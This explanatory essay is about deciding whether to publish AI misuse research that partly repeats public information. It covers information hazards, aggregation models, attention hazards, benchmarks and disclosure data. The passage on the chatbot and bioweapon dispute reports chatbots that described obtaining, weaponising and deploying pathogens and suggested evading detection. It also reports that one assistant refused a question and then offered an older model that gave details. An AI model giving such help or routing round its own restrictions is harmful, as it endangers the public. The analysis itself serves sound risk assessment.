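# Publishing AI research that partly repeats public information: when it adds risk and how researchers decide

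## What does it mean that a result is partly public already?

Research on how people could misuse artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes produces results that would help them do it. For example, a study of which chatbots write the most convincing scam letters warns the public, but scammers can also use it to pick a chatbot. Researchers who publish such work often respond that much of the material is already public, because other papers contain it, companies sell it, or existing software does the same job. The strength of this response depends on what "public" means, and a harmless invented example shows how much the meanings can differ.

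Suppose some archivists want a program that reads faded handwriting in old parish registers. Nobody has built one, but a paper on satellite photography describes a filter that happens to separate ink from stains. A statistics paper gives a method for guessing a half-legible word from its neighbours, and a third paper explains how to flatten images of curved pages. In a long thread on a genealogy forum, a hobbyist says he combined all three, lists the settings that worked for him, and mentions in passing that one formula in the statistics paper contains a misprint. The archivists combine the methods, correct the formula, test the program on ten thousand pages, write a manual and prepare to put everything online.

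Before they started, the method was public in the sense that it existed. All four pieces sat on websites open to anyone.

A genealogist may not find them, though, since few genealogists read about satellites. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an essay on dangerous biology, deliberately leaves one paragraph without citations for this reason. It argues that each link to an already public hazard may seem nearly harmless, but that together the links bring dangerous technical details within everyone's reach.

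A reader who finds the papers must also understand them. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) say that professional jargon and the know-how that laboratory scientists seldom put in papers can slow down someone who wants to misuse research. They warn that such barriers may not last as the scientific literature becomes more accessible. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this warning. It reports that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can bring people with little training in biology to expert level or above on computer-based tasks. If the finding carries over to other fields, old papers become easier to understand even if nothing new is published.

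A published result can be wrong, so a reader who acts on it before anyone has checked it takes a risk. Because of the misprint, someone who had only the statistics paper would build a program that failed, and would not know why. Other errors are more serious. Lewis and colleagues describe two papers that announced a new type of botulinum toxin, whose genetic sequence the researchers withheld as too dangerous to share. When other laboratories examined the strain, their results contradicted the earlier findings.

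Finally, even after a reader has found, understood and verified a method, it may take months of programming to get it working. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers or laboratories always publish working systems, and that they often omit the models, data or source code needed for straightforward replication.

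"Public" can mean that information exists somewhere, or that people can find it, understand it, know it is correct, or use it without further work. The archivists could truthfully say that their method was public all along, and their release would still supply most of what a genealogist lacked. This is a good thing with parish registers, but if the method were harmful, the same work could give a reader most of what they lacked to cause harm.

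### The basic terms

At a National Academies workshop, a participant, Diggans, asked for a shared vocabulary on information hazards so that people "don't talk past each other." The central term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, learning when a family will be away could help a burglar. Bostrom did not try to settle how the harms of knowledge compare with its benefits.

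Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards separates data hazards, such as a detailed blueprint, from idea hazards, where a capable reader needs only a general idea, or sometimes just a demonstration that something is possible, to start work. The catalogue also includes attention hazards, where the risk comes from making a known danger stand out. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

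Research is *dual use* if people can use it for both good and harm. For example, engineers can use a program that finds software flaws to repair them, but intruders can use it to exploit them. So much research is dual use that the label alone is little help in deciding what to publish. Lewis and colleagues found no clear line in biology between information that could only do harm and information that anyone can safely share.

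*Uplift* is how much better someone performs a harmful task with a given source of help than without it. In an invented example, of every 100 untrained people who attempt a certain kind of fraud, 10 succeed with a web search, 28 with the chatbots already on the market, and 30 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 successes per hundred people over web search and 2 over existing chatbots.

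Both numbers are correct. They differ because each uses a different *baseline*, the state of the world against which researchers measure what publication adds. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, with three downloadable models that were already out (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). They also compared it with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's o3, which stood in for what a determined misuser could get out of a closed model. Other developers compare their models with human performance, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the industry has no shared baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says comparing a new model with others on offer is useful, but advises against making that the only comparison.

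*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what exists without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of marginal risk to downloadable models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much these models add to the risk of deliberate misuse that closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI, defines the term similarly.

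Marginal risk depends on uplift, how many people try, and how much damage each success does. In the invented example, suppose 50 people attempt the fraud with existing chatbots, and 14 succeed. If news of the new model draws in 50 more people, 30 of the 100 succeed. The uplift is still 2 per hundred, but the number of frauds has more than doubled.

The last term is *counterfactual availability*, which means whether a person would have obtained the information, in usable form and in time, if nobody had published it. If another archive was a month away from releasing the same handwriting program, genealogists would have had it soon anyway. Counterfactual availability can differ from person to person. Lewis and colleagues point out that sophisticated adversaries probably know an easy finding already or will rediscover it, while many unsophisticated ones might never discover it on their own.

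### What AI researchers release

An AI project usually produces several things that researchers can publish separately. Partnership on AI, which brings companies and research groups together on AI policy, lists research insights, data, models, code and user interfaces, and suggests that researchers decide about each in turn. When the subject is misuse, two other outputs matter as much: benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) and reports on what a model could do in safety tests.

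| Result | What it can add to material that is already known |
|---|---|
| Paper | An ordered explanation, and the researchers' word that they checked the claim |
| Benchmark | A comparison of which systems or methods work best |
| Dataset | The labour of collecting, cleaning and labelling, and material for training a model |
| Code | A working version, so that the reader need not build one |
| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output) | A trained capability that people can run and alter on their own machines |
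| Evaluation report | Evidence that a suspected misuse is, or is not, within a model's reach |

How much code or weights add to a published method depends on their details. Partnership on AI notes that code that trains a model on a single graphics processor is far less useful to someone who wants to misuse it than code that scales easily to hundreds of them. This holds even when both implement the same published method. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so Kapoor and colleagues describe releasing weights as irreversible. A company that instead runs the model on its own servers can restrict or block a customer who abuses it.

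Evaluation reports can add risk, even though they look like the mildest item in the table because they can consist of little more than scores. A report may confirm that a threat is real when everything else about it is already public. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidelines from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists the research question and general scientific domain of a biological safety test among the things developers can safely publish. High-level findings should normally be published too, but the guidelines make an exception for a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat, which may be too sensitive to publish even in outline.

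In the impact statement of the novice study in biology, the researchers concede that the headline result is itself an attention hazard, because it draws attention to the fact that language models lower a barrier. They published the aggregated results but left out *operational detail*, the part of a result that lets a reader carry out the harmful use.

Researchers who leave out parts of their work are not always doing so out of caution. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, found that 43% of the papers came without code and did not name security as the reason. Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute such omissions largely to practical and commercial motives.

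### Two questions about a release

Anyone deciding whether to release partly public material has to ask whether the release adds risk and, if so, whether the benefits justify it. The claim that the material is already public helps answer only the first question. Small benefits are enough if the release adds no risk, but a release that does add risk may still be worth publishing if readers gain enough from it.

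*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how posts on public websites can sway what AI search engines cite, combines arguments about added risk and benefit in its case for publication. The argument about risk is that a market for such manipulation already exists. The argument about benefit is that without the study's measurements, nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The researchers also expect the measurements to help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy or observe the know-how. Yet they decline to release their templates for generating content, since these would directly lower the barrier to misuse. That decision makes sense only if something for sale somewhere is less public than something free and ready to use, and the researchers were right to make that distinction.

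Lewis and colleagues similarly say that highly hazardous information should give a significant capacity for harm beyond what is "already widely available". Being widely available is a much stricter condition than existing somewhere, and the handwriting method would not have met it.

People have more often asserted that a model adds little risk than measured how much it adds. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, but reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk downloadable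 models add compared with closed ones. Even so, the added risk may well be low in many of these cases.

Withholding a result can also do harm. In the botulinum case, withholding the sequence severely limited how many groups could work on countermeasures, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have led to a faster assessment of the danger.

### Openness as the default

AI researchers have traditionally expected anyone who wants to withhold a result to justify doing so. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that early leaders of machine learning deliberately created the norm of openness so that others could evaluate each advance and build on it. Partnership on AI adds that openness lets outside readers catch errors, newcomers learn by repeating experiments, and the public share in technology that a company might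 otherwise keep to itself. Researchers protested when the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* appeared behind a paywall, and by 2019 many leading conferences were demanding that researchers release code and data.

Worry about misuse was already growing. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, published in 2018, calls for restricting public dissemination when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable, but it also calls for AI research to remain open to all. The argument over openness became heated in February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious use. Some researchers welcomed the decision. Others, including Zachary Lipton, suggested that it was futile or a way to create hype.

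Whittlestone and Ovadya attributed much of the disagreement to different beliefs about facts. People disagreed about how likely misuse was and how its danger compared with that of a few rich laboratories controlling the field. They also disagreed about whether withholding research would achieve anything if another group would soon release the same thing, and whether far more capable systems were close enough to justify new habits now. Google said in 2019 that it generally sought to share its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse. One factor it considered was "nature and uniqueness", and uniqueness depends on how much of the material is already public.

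*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) still treats transparency as the default but allows researchers to withhold hazardous material as a documented exception. It warns that researchers could use this exception as a cover for "selective opacity" unless there is a procedure for deciding who may invoke it and on what grounds.

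## When do known pieces add up to a new risk?

*Aggregation* means combining separate pieces of public information so that the whole shows or enables something that the pieces do not. The archivists' handwriting program is an example, since none of its published parts could read a parish register on its own. Government lawyers use similar reasoning, called mosaic theory, to keep collections of harmless-looking facts secret.

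People who think aggregation adds risk argue that a harmful project usually needs several pieces of information and fails if one is missing. They expect most people who might attempt the project to find only some of the pieces. A compilation gives them the rest, so more people can complete the project even though every fact in the compilation was already public. Critics usually dispute the claim that most people would find only some of the pieces. If would-be misusers already have them all, a compilation only saves them time.

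One dispute over influenza research was about a combination of known mutations. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier presented a modified bird flu virus that had become contagious between mammals in his laboratory. According to Lewis and colleagues, each of its mutations already occurred in natural strains, but no natural strain had all of them. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the work. Opponents feared that publication would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain, while supporters wanted the people who monitor bird flu to know which mutations to look for.

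### Which pieces matter most

Lewis and colleagues offer two rules of thumb for research that supplies one "piece of the puzzle". The first is that a piece is more hazardous when more of the other pieces are already known. The second is that the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous, because they help most in solving the puzzle. The hardest piece may be *tacit knowledge* (the unwritten know-how of practitioners) or an innovation with many uses, rather than an experimental result.

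A simple model makes these rules more exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a project needs *n* pieces of information, and a person finds each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that the person finds all of them is the product:

chance of having every piece = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If a person has a 0.5 probability of finding each of five pieces, the chance of finding all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. Reading a complete compilation raises that chance to 100%, which is 32 times higher. A skilled person who finds each piece with probability 0.95 already has a 77% chance of finding all five, so the same compilation raises their chance by a factor of only 1.3.

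Pieces are rarely equally hard to find. Suppose someone has a 0.9 probability of finding each of four pieces and a 0.1 probability of finding the fifth. Their chance of finding all five is then 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 6.6%, and the effect of publishing a piece depends on which one it is.

| Chance of finding each piece | What someone publishes | Chance of having all five, before and after | Multiplied by |
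|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all five | All five | 3.1% → 100% | 32 |
| 0.95 for all five | All five | 77% → 100% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 for four, 0.1 for one | The hard piece | 6.6% → 66% | 10 |
| 0.9 for four, 0.1 for one | One easy piece | 6.6% → 7.3% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 for four, 0.1 for one | All four easy pieces | 6.6% → 10% | 1.5 |

The last row is the most useful for researchers who write surveys. A long review that gathers everything except the hard piece can add much less risk than a short paragraph that contains it.

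The model also shows why a piece is less hazardous when the others are missing. If the probability of finding each piece is 0.5, publishing one always doubles the chance of having the full set. That chance rises from 3.1% to 6.3% for someone who still has to find the other four, and from 50% to 100% for someone who already has them. The increase in the number of people who succeed is 16 times as large in the second case. Reporting only the multiplier, or only the difference, can therefore make the same release look alarming or trivial.

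In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a fuller model of this kind for biological risk, with a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones. More powerful actors are more likely to get through each step. The model implies that if an attack or accident happened, a powerful actor was probably responsible, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. *Who Should We Fear More* also finds that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most, which agrees with the puzzle heuristics.

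A compilation that removes steps from a task can help amateurs much more than experts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one expert group passes each step with probability 0.95, and 100 amateurs each pass with probability 0.3. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.77 for the expert group and 0.24 for all the amateurs together. If a compilation removes two of the steps, the expert group's figure rises to 0.86 and the amateurs' figure rises to 2.7.

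### What the model leaves out

Real pieces are not independent, so the share of people who have all five can be far from 3.1%. Suppose half of the people searching are trained librarians who find everything, and the other half find nothing. Each piece still has a 0.5 probability of being found, but half of the searchers have all five, so a compilation only doubles the number of people with the full set. If the pieces instead come from distant fields, people who know one are unlikely to know the others, and the share with all five may be well below 3.1%. The handwriting program was like this until the hobbyist's forum post connected the three papers.

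The model also assumes that anyone who has the pieces knows what to do with them. A genealogist could have all three papers and not realise that a filter for satellite images would help with faded ink. Much of a compiler's work is picking the few relevant papers out of thousands and discarding methods that fail. Suppose only one in five people with all the pieces would realise that they fit together. The chance of success without a compilation would then fall from 3.1% to about 0.6%, and a compilation that explains the connection would multiply that chance by 160.

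To cause harm, a person also needs materials, money, equipment, practical skill and the intention to use them. If only 2% of the people with complete information could do the practical work, the compilation in the first example would raise the chance of success from 0.06% to 2%. That is still 32 times higher, but 98% of readers would fail. Lewis and colleagues note, however, that information can sometimes substitute for other resources. For example, a cheaper method is most useful to people who were short of money, and may help them more than another fact about the expensive method.

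Finally, the probabilities change over time. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish warn in a forum essay on information hazards in biology that safe information can become dangerous as technology improves. They point out that scientists put the genome of one deadly virus online before anyone could build a virus from its sequence, and that the machines for this later became cheap. In the model, a compilation with four of the five pieces may be almost harmless until somebody invents the fifth, and by then nobody can withdraw the compilation.

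Crawford and colleagues also worry about too much silence. They have seen people shut down conversations about biological risks as information hazards even when the information was already available, which makes it harder for people looking for solutions to find one another. The model leaves out this downside because it includes only people who want to do harm.

### How to score a combination

Several recent tests of AI systems try to score aggregation directly. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put hazardous scientific questions to 31 AI systems and used software to grade the answers. The software splits each answer into up to ten technical claims and searches the web and specialist databases for each one. It then rates each claim on how easily a reader could find it in public sources and on how hard it would be to combine those scattered sources into the form the answer gives.

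A language model reviews these ratings and scores "net-new risk" from 1 to 4. It can give a high score even when every claim is public, if the AI system was the first to combine fragments from different disciplines into a workable harmful procedure.

Experts seem to disagree less about the risk of a combination when they rate it separately from overall harm. Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate the answers to 173 questions, which took an average of almost an hour and a half per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the raters' agreement was 0.77 for net-new risk but only 0.57 for a single overall harm score. The software's ratings of net-new risk also agreed fairly well with the raters', although an automated search can miss an obscure source and make a public claim look new.

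Other scoring rules are simpler. *CourtGuard* (2026), a system for checking AI output against written policies, rates an answer by whether it consolidates information from several specialised sources and by what share of the necessary knowledge or effort it supplies. It treats theoretical material as low risk if more than 90% of the knowledge needed to carry it out is missing. *WildSEEK* (2026), which evaluates how language models respond to people seeking information, fails any answer that leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal", including an incomplete answer that is precise enough to narrow the search substantially.

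Applying these rules to the same text can lead to opposite conclusions. In the example with one hard piece, the four easy pieces make up 80% of the facts but raise the chance of success by half, while the hard piece is 20% of the facts and raises it tenfold. A reviewer who counts facts would worry more about a document containing the easy pieces than one containing the hard piece, even though the hard piece adds more risk. *CourtGuard*'s question about effort works better, since finding the hard piece takes most of the effort, and *WildSEEK*'s rule would catch the hard piece on its own. But researchers who applied *WildSEEK*'s rule literally would publish very little, because almost any useful paper on misuse brings some reader slightly closer to a harmful goal.

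### The dispute over chatbots and biological weapons

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) brought the question of whether public facts can add up to something dangerous to a much wider audience. It drew on more than a dozen conversations between chatbots and biosecurity experts, some of whom AI companies had hired to test their products. According to the newspaper, the chatbots described how to obtain genetic material, turn it into weapons and deploy them, and some suggested ways to avoid detection. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, asked the newspaper to withhold the name of a pathogen and other specifics in case they inspired an attack.

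In the original report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that the conversations lacked enough detail to let someone cause harm. Only Google defended its chatbot's answers to the experts by saying that the information was public, although SFist, a San Francisco news site, attributed that defence to the companies as a group. OpenAI said that the example put to it did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm. It made the public-information argument about a different case, in which a doctor had consulted ChatGPT and Indian police had arrested him or her on an accusation of planning a poisoning. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic argued that plausible text is very different from what someone would need in order to act.

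The experts who objected were concerned about more than the individual facts. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared transcripts in which the bots, according to The New York Times, "paired scientific rigour with strategic reasoning." Relman said a chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic."

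Google's reply does not answer this objection, because the experts were alarmed by the choice of facts, their order and their fit to a particular target, all of which can be new even when every fact is public. Sanderford's reply is stronger because it applies to the whole plan. Good planning will not make a plan work if it contains errors or needs laboratory skills that no text can teach.

The virus expert Gustavo Palacios agreed with her about beginners. He compared viruses to the finest clocks and doubted that an amateur could take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. The newspaper also cited research, including a study backed by AI companies, which found that chatbots can help novices learn some laboratory skills but are not particularly helpful across the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

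Palacios was more concerned about experienced people, which complicates the simple model. In that model, a skilled person had a 0.95 chance of having each of the five pieces and gained little from a compilation, but this holds only if their expertise covers every piece. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the newspaper that the main problem for experienced actors is often turning a virus into a weapon, rather than making it, and that the chatbots' logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. If so, a skilled biologist's probabilities look more like 0.95 for four pieces and 0.1 for the fifth. The chance of having all five is then 8%, and a system that supplies the missing piece can raise it tenfold.

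Later events suggest that experienced users deserve the attention. In September 2026, The New York Times published *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic described five worrying cases and that the users were scientists. Scientists have many legitimate reasons to ask a chatbot about biology, so the cases show who asked for help but not how useful the help was.

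The transcripts have the same weakness. They show what the chatbots wrote, and several qualified readers found it worrying, but nobody tested whether a person could carry out the plans or would have done worse with a search engine. The experts may also have got better answers than a beginner would, because they knew what to ask. Relman's experience is some evidence against this, since the chatbot included steps he had not asked for.

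### When an AI system can do the compiling

If an AI system can assemble scattered sources on request, researchers might conclude that their own compilations no longer matter much. Some evidence supports this view. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), a paper on the limits of safety training, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 (2023) could give accurate information in risky domains that was public but hard to find. *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that the main danger is that a language model can explain such information to anyone, step by step, even if it is available elsewhere.

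Suppose, in this model, that an AI assistant raises a beginner's chance of finding each of five pieces from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of finding all five rises from 3.1% to 59%. A complete compilation would then multiply that chance by 1.7 instead of 32, because the assistant has already provided most of the benefit.

But suppose the assistant helps only with easy material, so that the chance of finding each of four easy pieces rises to 0.95 while the chance of finding a hard one stays at 0.1. The chance of having all five is still only 8%, and a compilation that includes the hard piece multiplies that chance by about 12. Whether AI systems make human compilations redundant therefore depends on whether they can also find the hard pieces.

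Li and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing ordinary language models with deep research agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of web searches and write up the results. The agents' average score for overall harm was 32.3% higher, but in most cases this was because they refused fewer questions. OpenAI's o3 model refused 82% of the hazardous questions, for example, while its deep research version refused 45%.

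In the eight pairs that Li and colleagues tested, the agent scored higher on net-new risk than its underlying or comparable model in three and lower in five. Google's deep research system scored 2.03, against 1.66 for the Gemini model it was paired with, while o3 scored 2.05 on its own and 1.92 as a deep research agent. These comparisons are rough, because the scores cover only the questions that each system answered, and that mix of questions changes with how often the system refuses. Still, they give little support to the idea that web search reliably makes a chatbot better at compiling dangerous material.

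Human compilers can also assure readers that the result is correct. A scientist who asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a dangerous virus received 8,000 words of instructions. He told The New York Times that they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Unlike an expert, a beginner cannot tell which parts of such an answer to trust. If human compilers have tested every step, the beginner no longer has that doubt.

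A company can also change what its system will answer. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions the newspaper had raised, including the one about the virus. These changes are imperfect. Claude refused to discuss an agricultural threat but offered to switch the reporters to an older version, which gave details. Anthropic said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Even an imperfect restriction slows some people down, whereas a published compilation stays available to everyone.

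A published compilation also stays available to AI systems. An agent can retrieve one document in which somebody has already reconciled five papers, instead of having to find and reconcile them itself, and pass the contents to a person who would never have read it. In this respect, AI search makes a careful human compilation more consequential.

"A chatbot could have written this" is a good defence of a compilation only if a chatbot could have written it for someone who did not already know the answer. To test this, researchers could ask someone unfamiliar with their result to try to get it from current systems, then have an expert check whether the answer includes the hardest piece and gets it right. They would have to do this in private, because a successful answer would contain the material they were considering releasing.

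## What does a new format add to a known idea?

A single public idea can become more useful through a *format change*, which turns it into, for example, a formal paper, a benchmark, a dataset or working code. Suppose a forum user remarks that chatbots can write letters that pass for a landlord's. Researchers might write a paper about the remark, test whether such letters fool volunteers, rank 20 chatbots by how many volunteers they fooled, or release a program that writes the letters automatically.

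The idea stays the same, but each format gives a would-be swindler something different. The paper draws attention to one trick among many, and the test confirms that it works. The ranking shows the swindler which chatbot to use, and the program lets them carry out the trick without any skill.

### How attention shortens a search

An attention hazard is the risk of making a known danger stand out. Bostrom explains that an adversary looking for the most effective way to do harm has countless options to search through, so anyone who singles out a few potent ones shortens the search. In his example, if a country concentrates its public debate on defending against viral attacks, its enemies may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. This is awkward for safety researchers, because the better they identify the greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions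 are to an adversary.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are *n* published methods, only one of them works, and someone tries them one at a time in random order:

average number of tries = (n + 1) ÷ 2

Searching through 1,000 methods takes about 500 tries on average. A paper that narrows the list to ten reduces this to five or six, which removes about 99% of the work even though the paper contains no new method.

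The number of tries saved depends on how often the shortlist contains the working method. If it does only half the time, the average rises to about 256 tries, because in the other half of cases the reader wastes ten tries and then has to search the remaining 990. The time each try takes also matters. At one try a week, the full search takes almost ten years on average and the short one takes less than six weeks, so the paper could make an impractical project feasible. If a computer can try all 1,000 methods in a minute, the paper saves almost no time.

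Discussing public knowledge can still add risk, because an option can be public and still be number 700 on the list of things to try. Some people deny this and hold that discussing public knowledge is never hazardous. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, records their view in a summary of writing on information hazards. A commenter, Florian Dorner, replies that such a blanket rule would make it too easy to rationalise a disclosure. The summary also includes a weaker claim, that attention hazards shrink once a subject is widely discussed. This fits the calculation, since a paper about the option at the top of everyone's list saves nobody any tries.

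Nonlinear's summary also mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules. Such poisoning had long been possible but, according to the summary, started happening all at once when it was publicised. This anecdote cannot show how many poisonings the publicity caused.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used AI to search for software flaws. They wrote that they had concentrated on memory corruption, a class of errors in how programs handle memory, because such errors are relatively easy to confirm (quoted in Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Programmers had known about these errors for decades, but the researchers' explanation added new information about where an AI search was likely to succeed. That information was available to attackers as well as defenders.

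Such advice can also mislead. Mosk found that when large companies later gained access to a stronger Anthropic model, their disclosures of other kinds of flaws rose at least as much as their disclosures of memory errors. An attacker who followed the advice closely would have ignored many of the flaws that AI could find.

Trying to conceal an idea also carries risk. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. A researcher who never mentions an obscure method avoids this problem, but one who publicly demands the removal of someone else's paper on it may draw more attention to the method than the paper did.

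### Tests, rankings and working code

People who notice an idea still have to find out whether it works. Suppose one idea in five works and each takes ten weeks to try. Someone starting from untested ideas needs 50 weeks on average to get one to work. If a trustworthy paper identifies a working idea, they need only ten. A paper showing that a popular idea fails could also save them time, although it could instead lead them to give up.

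The idea that an AI system might break into a company's network without human help is old. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published evidence for it. According to Mosk, the institute ran a simulated attack with 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test confirmed only that a model could take over an undefended network.

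Rankings help people choose between options that all work to some degree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used the ExploitBench benchmark to test how well models write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Defenders can use these scores to judge how urgently they need to prepare.

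Attackers can use benchmark scores to choose a model, but only from the models they can get. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and the public versions of the next two models restrict high-risk cyber uses. If 20 available models all score between 50 and 52, a ranking hardly helps anyone, but if one of them scores 90, the ranking could save an attacker from testing all 20. Benchmarks can also rank targets. A table of how often each chatbot complies with harmful requests identifies the easiest one to abuse, which is one reason some teams withhold benchmark results.

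Working code helps people who know what to do but cannot do it. ExploitGym, another benchmark that Mosk cites, consists of 898 real software flaws that were already known. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 produced them for 120. Even the strongest model failed on more than 80% of the flaws, so a working exploit was still worth much more than knowledge of the flaw.

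Beginners and experts therefore benefit from different formats. A beginner can run a finished program but may be unable to use a ranking of techniques, while an expert can write the program and may care more about which technique to choose. In the earlier model, where a project needs several pieces, a new format makes one piece easier to obtain or use, but the person still needs the others.

### Attacks on published software flaws

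Software security offers some of the best evidence on format changes, because a flaw usually becomes public in stages. Someone who finds a flaw commonly gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix, called a *patch*. The vendor or another organisation then publishes a description of the flaw with an identifying number. Later, a researcher may publish exploit code, and attackers may use the flaw with or without that code. Public records date many of these events, so economists can compare attacks before and after each one.

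Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied how attacks change when a flaw becomes public and when a patch appears (*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, 2006). They used 14 honeypots (decoy computers with no legitimate users) and followed 328 randomly chosen flaws through nine short observation periods between November 2002 and December 2003.

In a simple before-and-after comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, relative to flaws that stayed secret. Patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. The result for patches depends on the method, however. When Arora and colleagues compared each flaw with itself without accounting for elapsed time, patched flaws attracted 0.17 more attacks a day than published flaws without patches. When they accounted for it, patching a known flaw again reduced attacks,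 while patching a secret one caused a spike that gradually faded.

Arora and colleagues also measured the time until the first attack, which averaged 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws with one. They think attackers learn something from the patch that helps them build tools faster. If so, a patch is itself a format change, since it describes the same flaw in the form of a correction. The averages do not adjust for other differences between the two groups of flaws, so the patch may not explain the whole gap.

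The 2006 study also tested whether attacks increased when exploit code, or an explanation of how to exploit the flaw, was public, and found no statistically detectable effect. This is weak evidence that exploit code is harmless, because attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, and honeypots cannot detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws disclosed in full with those disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier, spread faster and reached more of the target population, but the total volume of attacks was no higher. The timing still matters because early attacks reach users who have not yet installed the patch. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers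 prefer to strike when security staff are busy.

Mosk also cites evidence that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. This does not contradict Mitra and Ransbotham, who compared two ways of disclosing flaws rather than the periods before and after disclosure.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. The project had twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined in June. Chinese and Russian companies could not take part because Anthropic already barred them from its models.

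The project was a natural test of whether publishing many more flaws helps attackers. Mosk collected all 176,384 flaws that received a standard identifier between January 2024 and October 2026, along with 720 that appeared only in a Chinese database. He identified the ones attackers had used from two catalogues of known attacks, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck. He took the dates of public exploit code from four other collections.

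He mainly compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. He also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 flaws per firm each month. Their disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose by about 150%. The increase was smaller and less certain relative to the other large firms. Vendors did not take detectably longer to fix reported flaws. Independent researchers who had previously worked on the Glasswing firms' software reported fewer flaws there and more in other companies' products.

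Mosk checked whether the first public evidence of an attack appeared within one, two or three months of a flaw's publication. He left out flaws that had not yet been public for the full period, since recent flaws would otherwise look safer than they were. The table gives changes in the percentage of the Glasswing firms' flaws, relative to each comparison group.

| What happened to the flaw | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 other large firms |
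|---|---|---|
| Attackers used it within one month | Down 0.92 points, from 1.42% | No clear change |
| Attackers used it within three months | No clear change | Down 1.24 points, from 1.89% |
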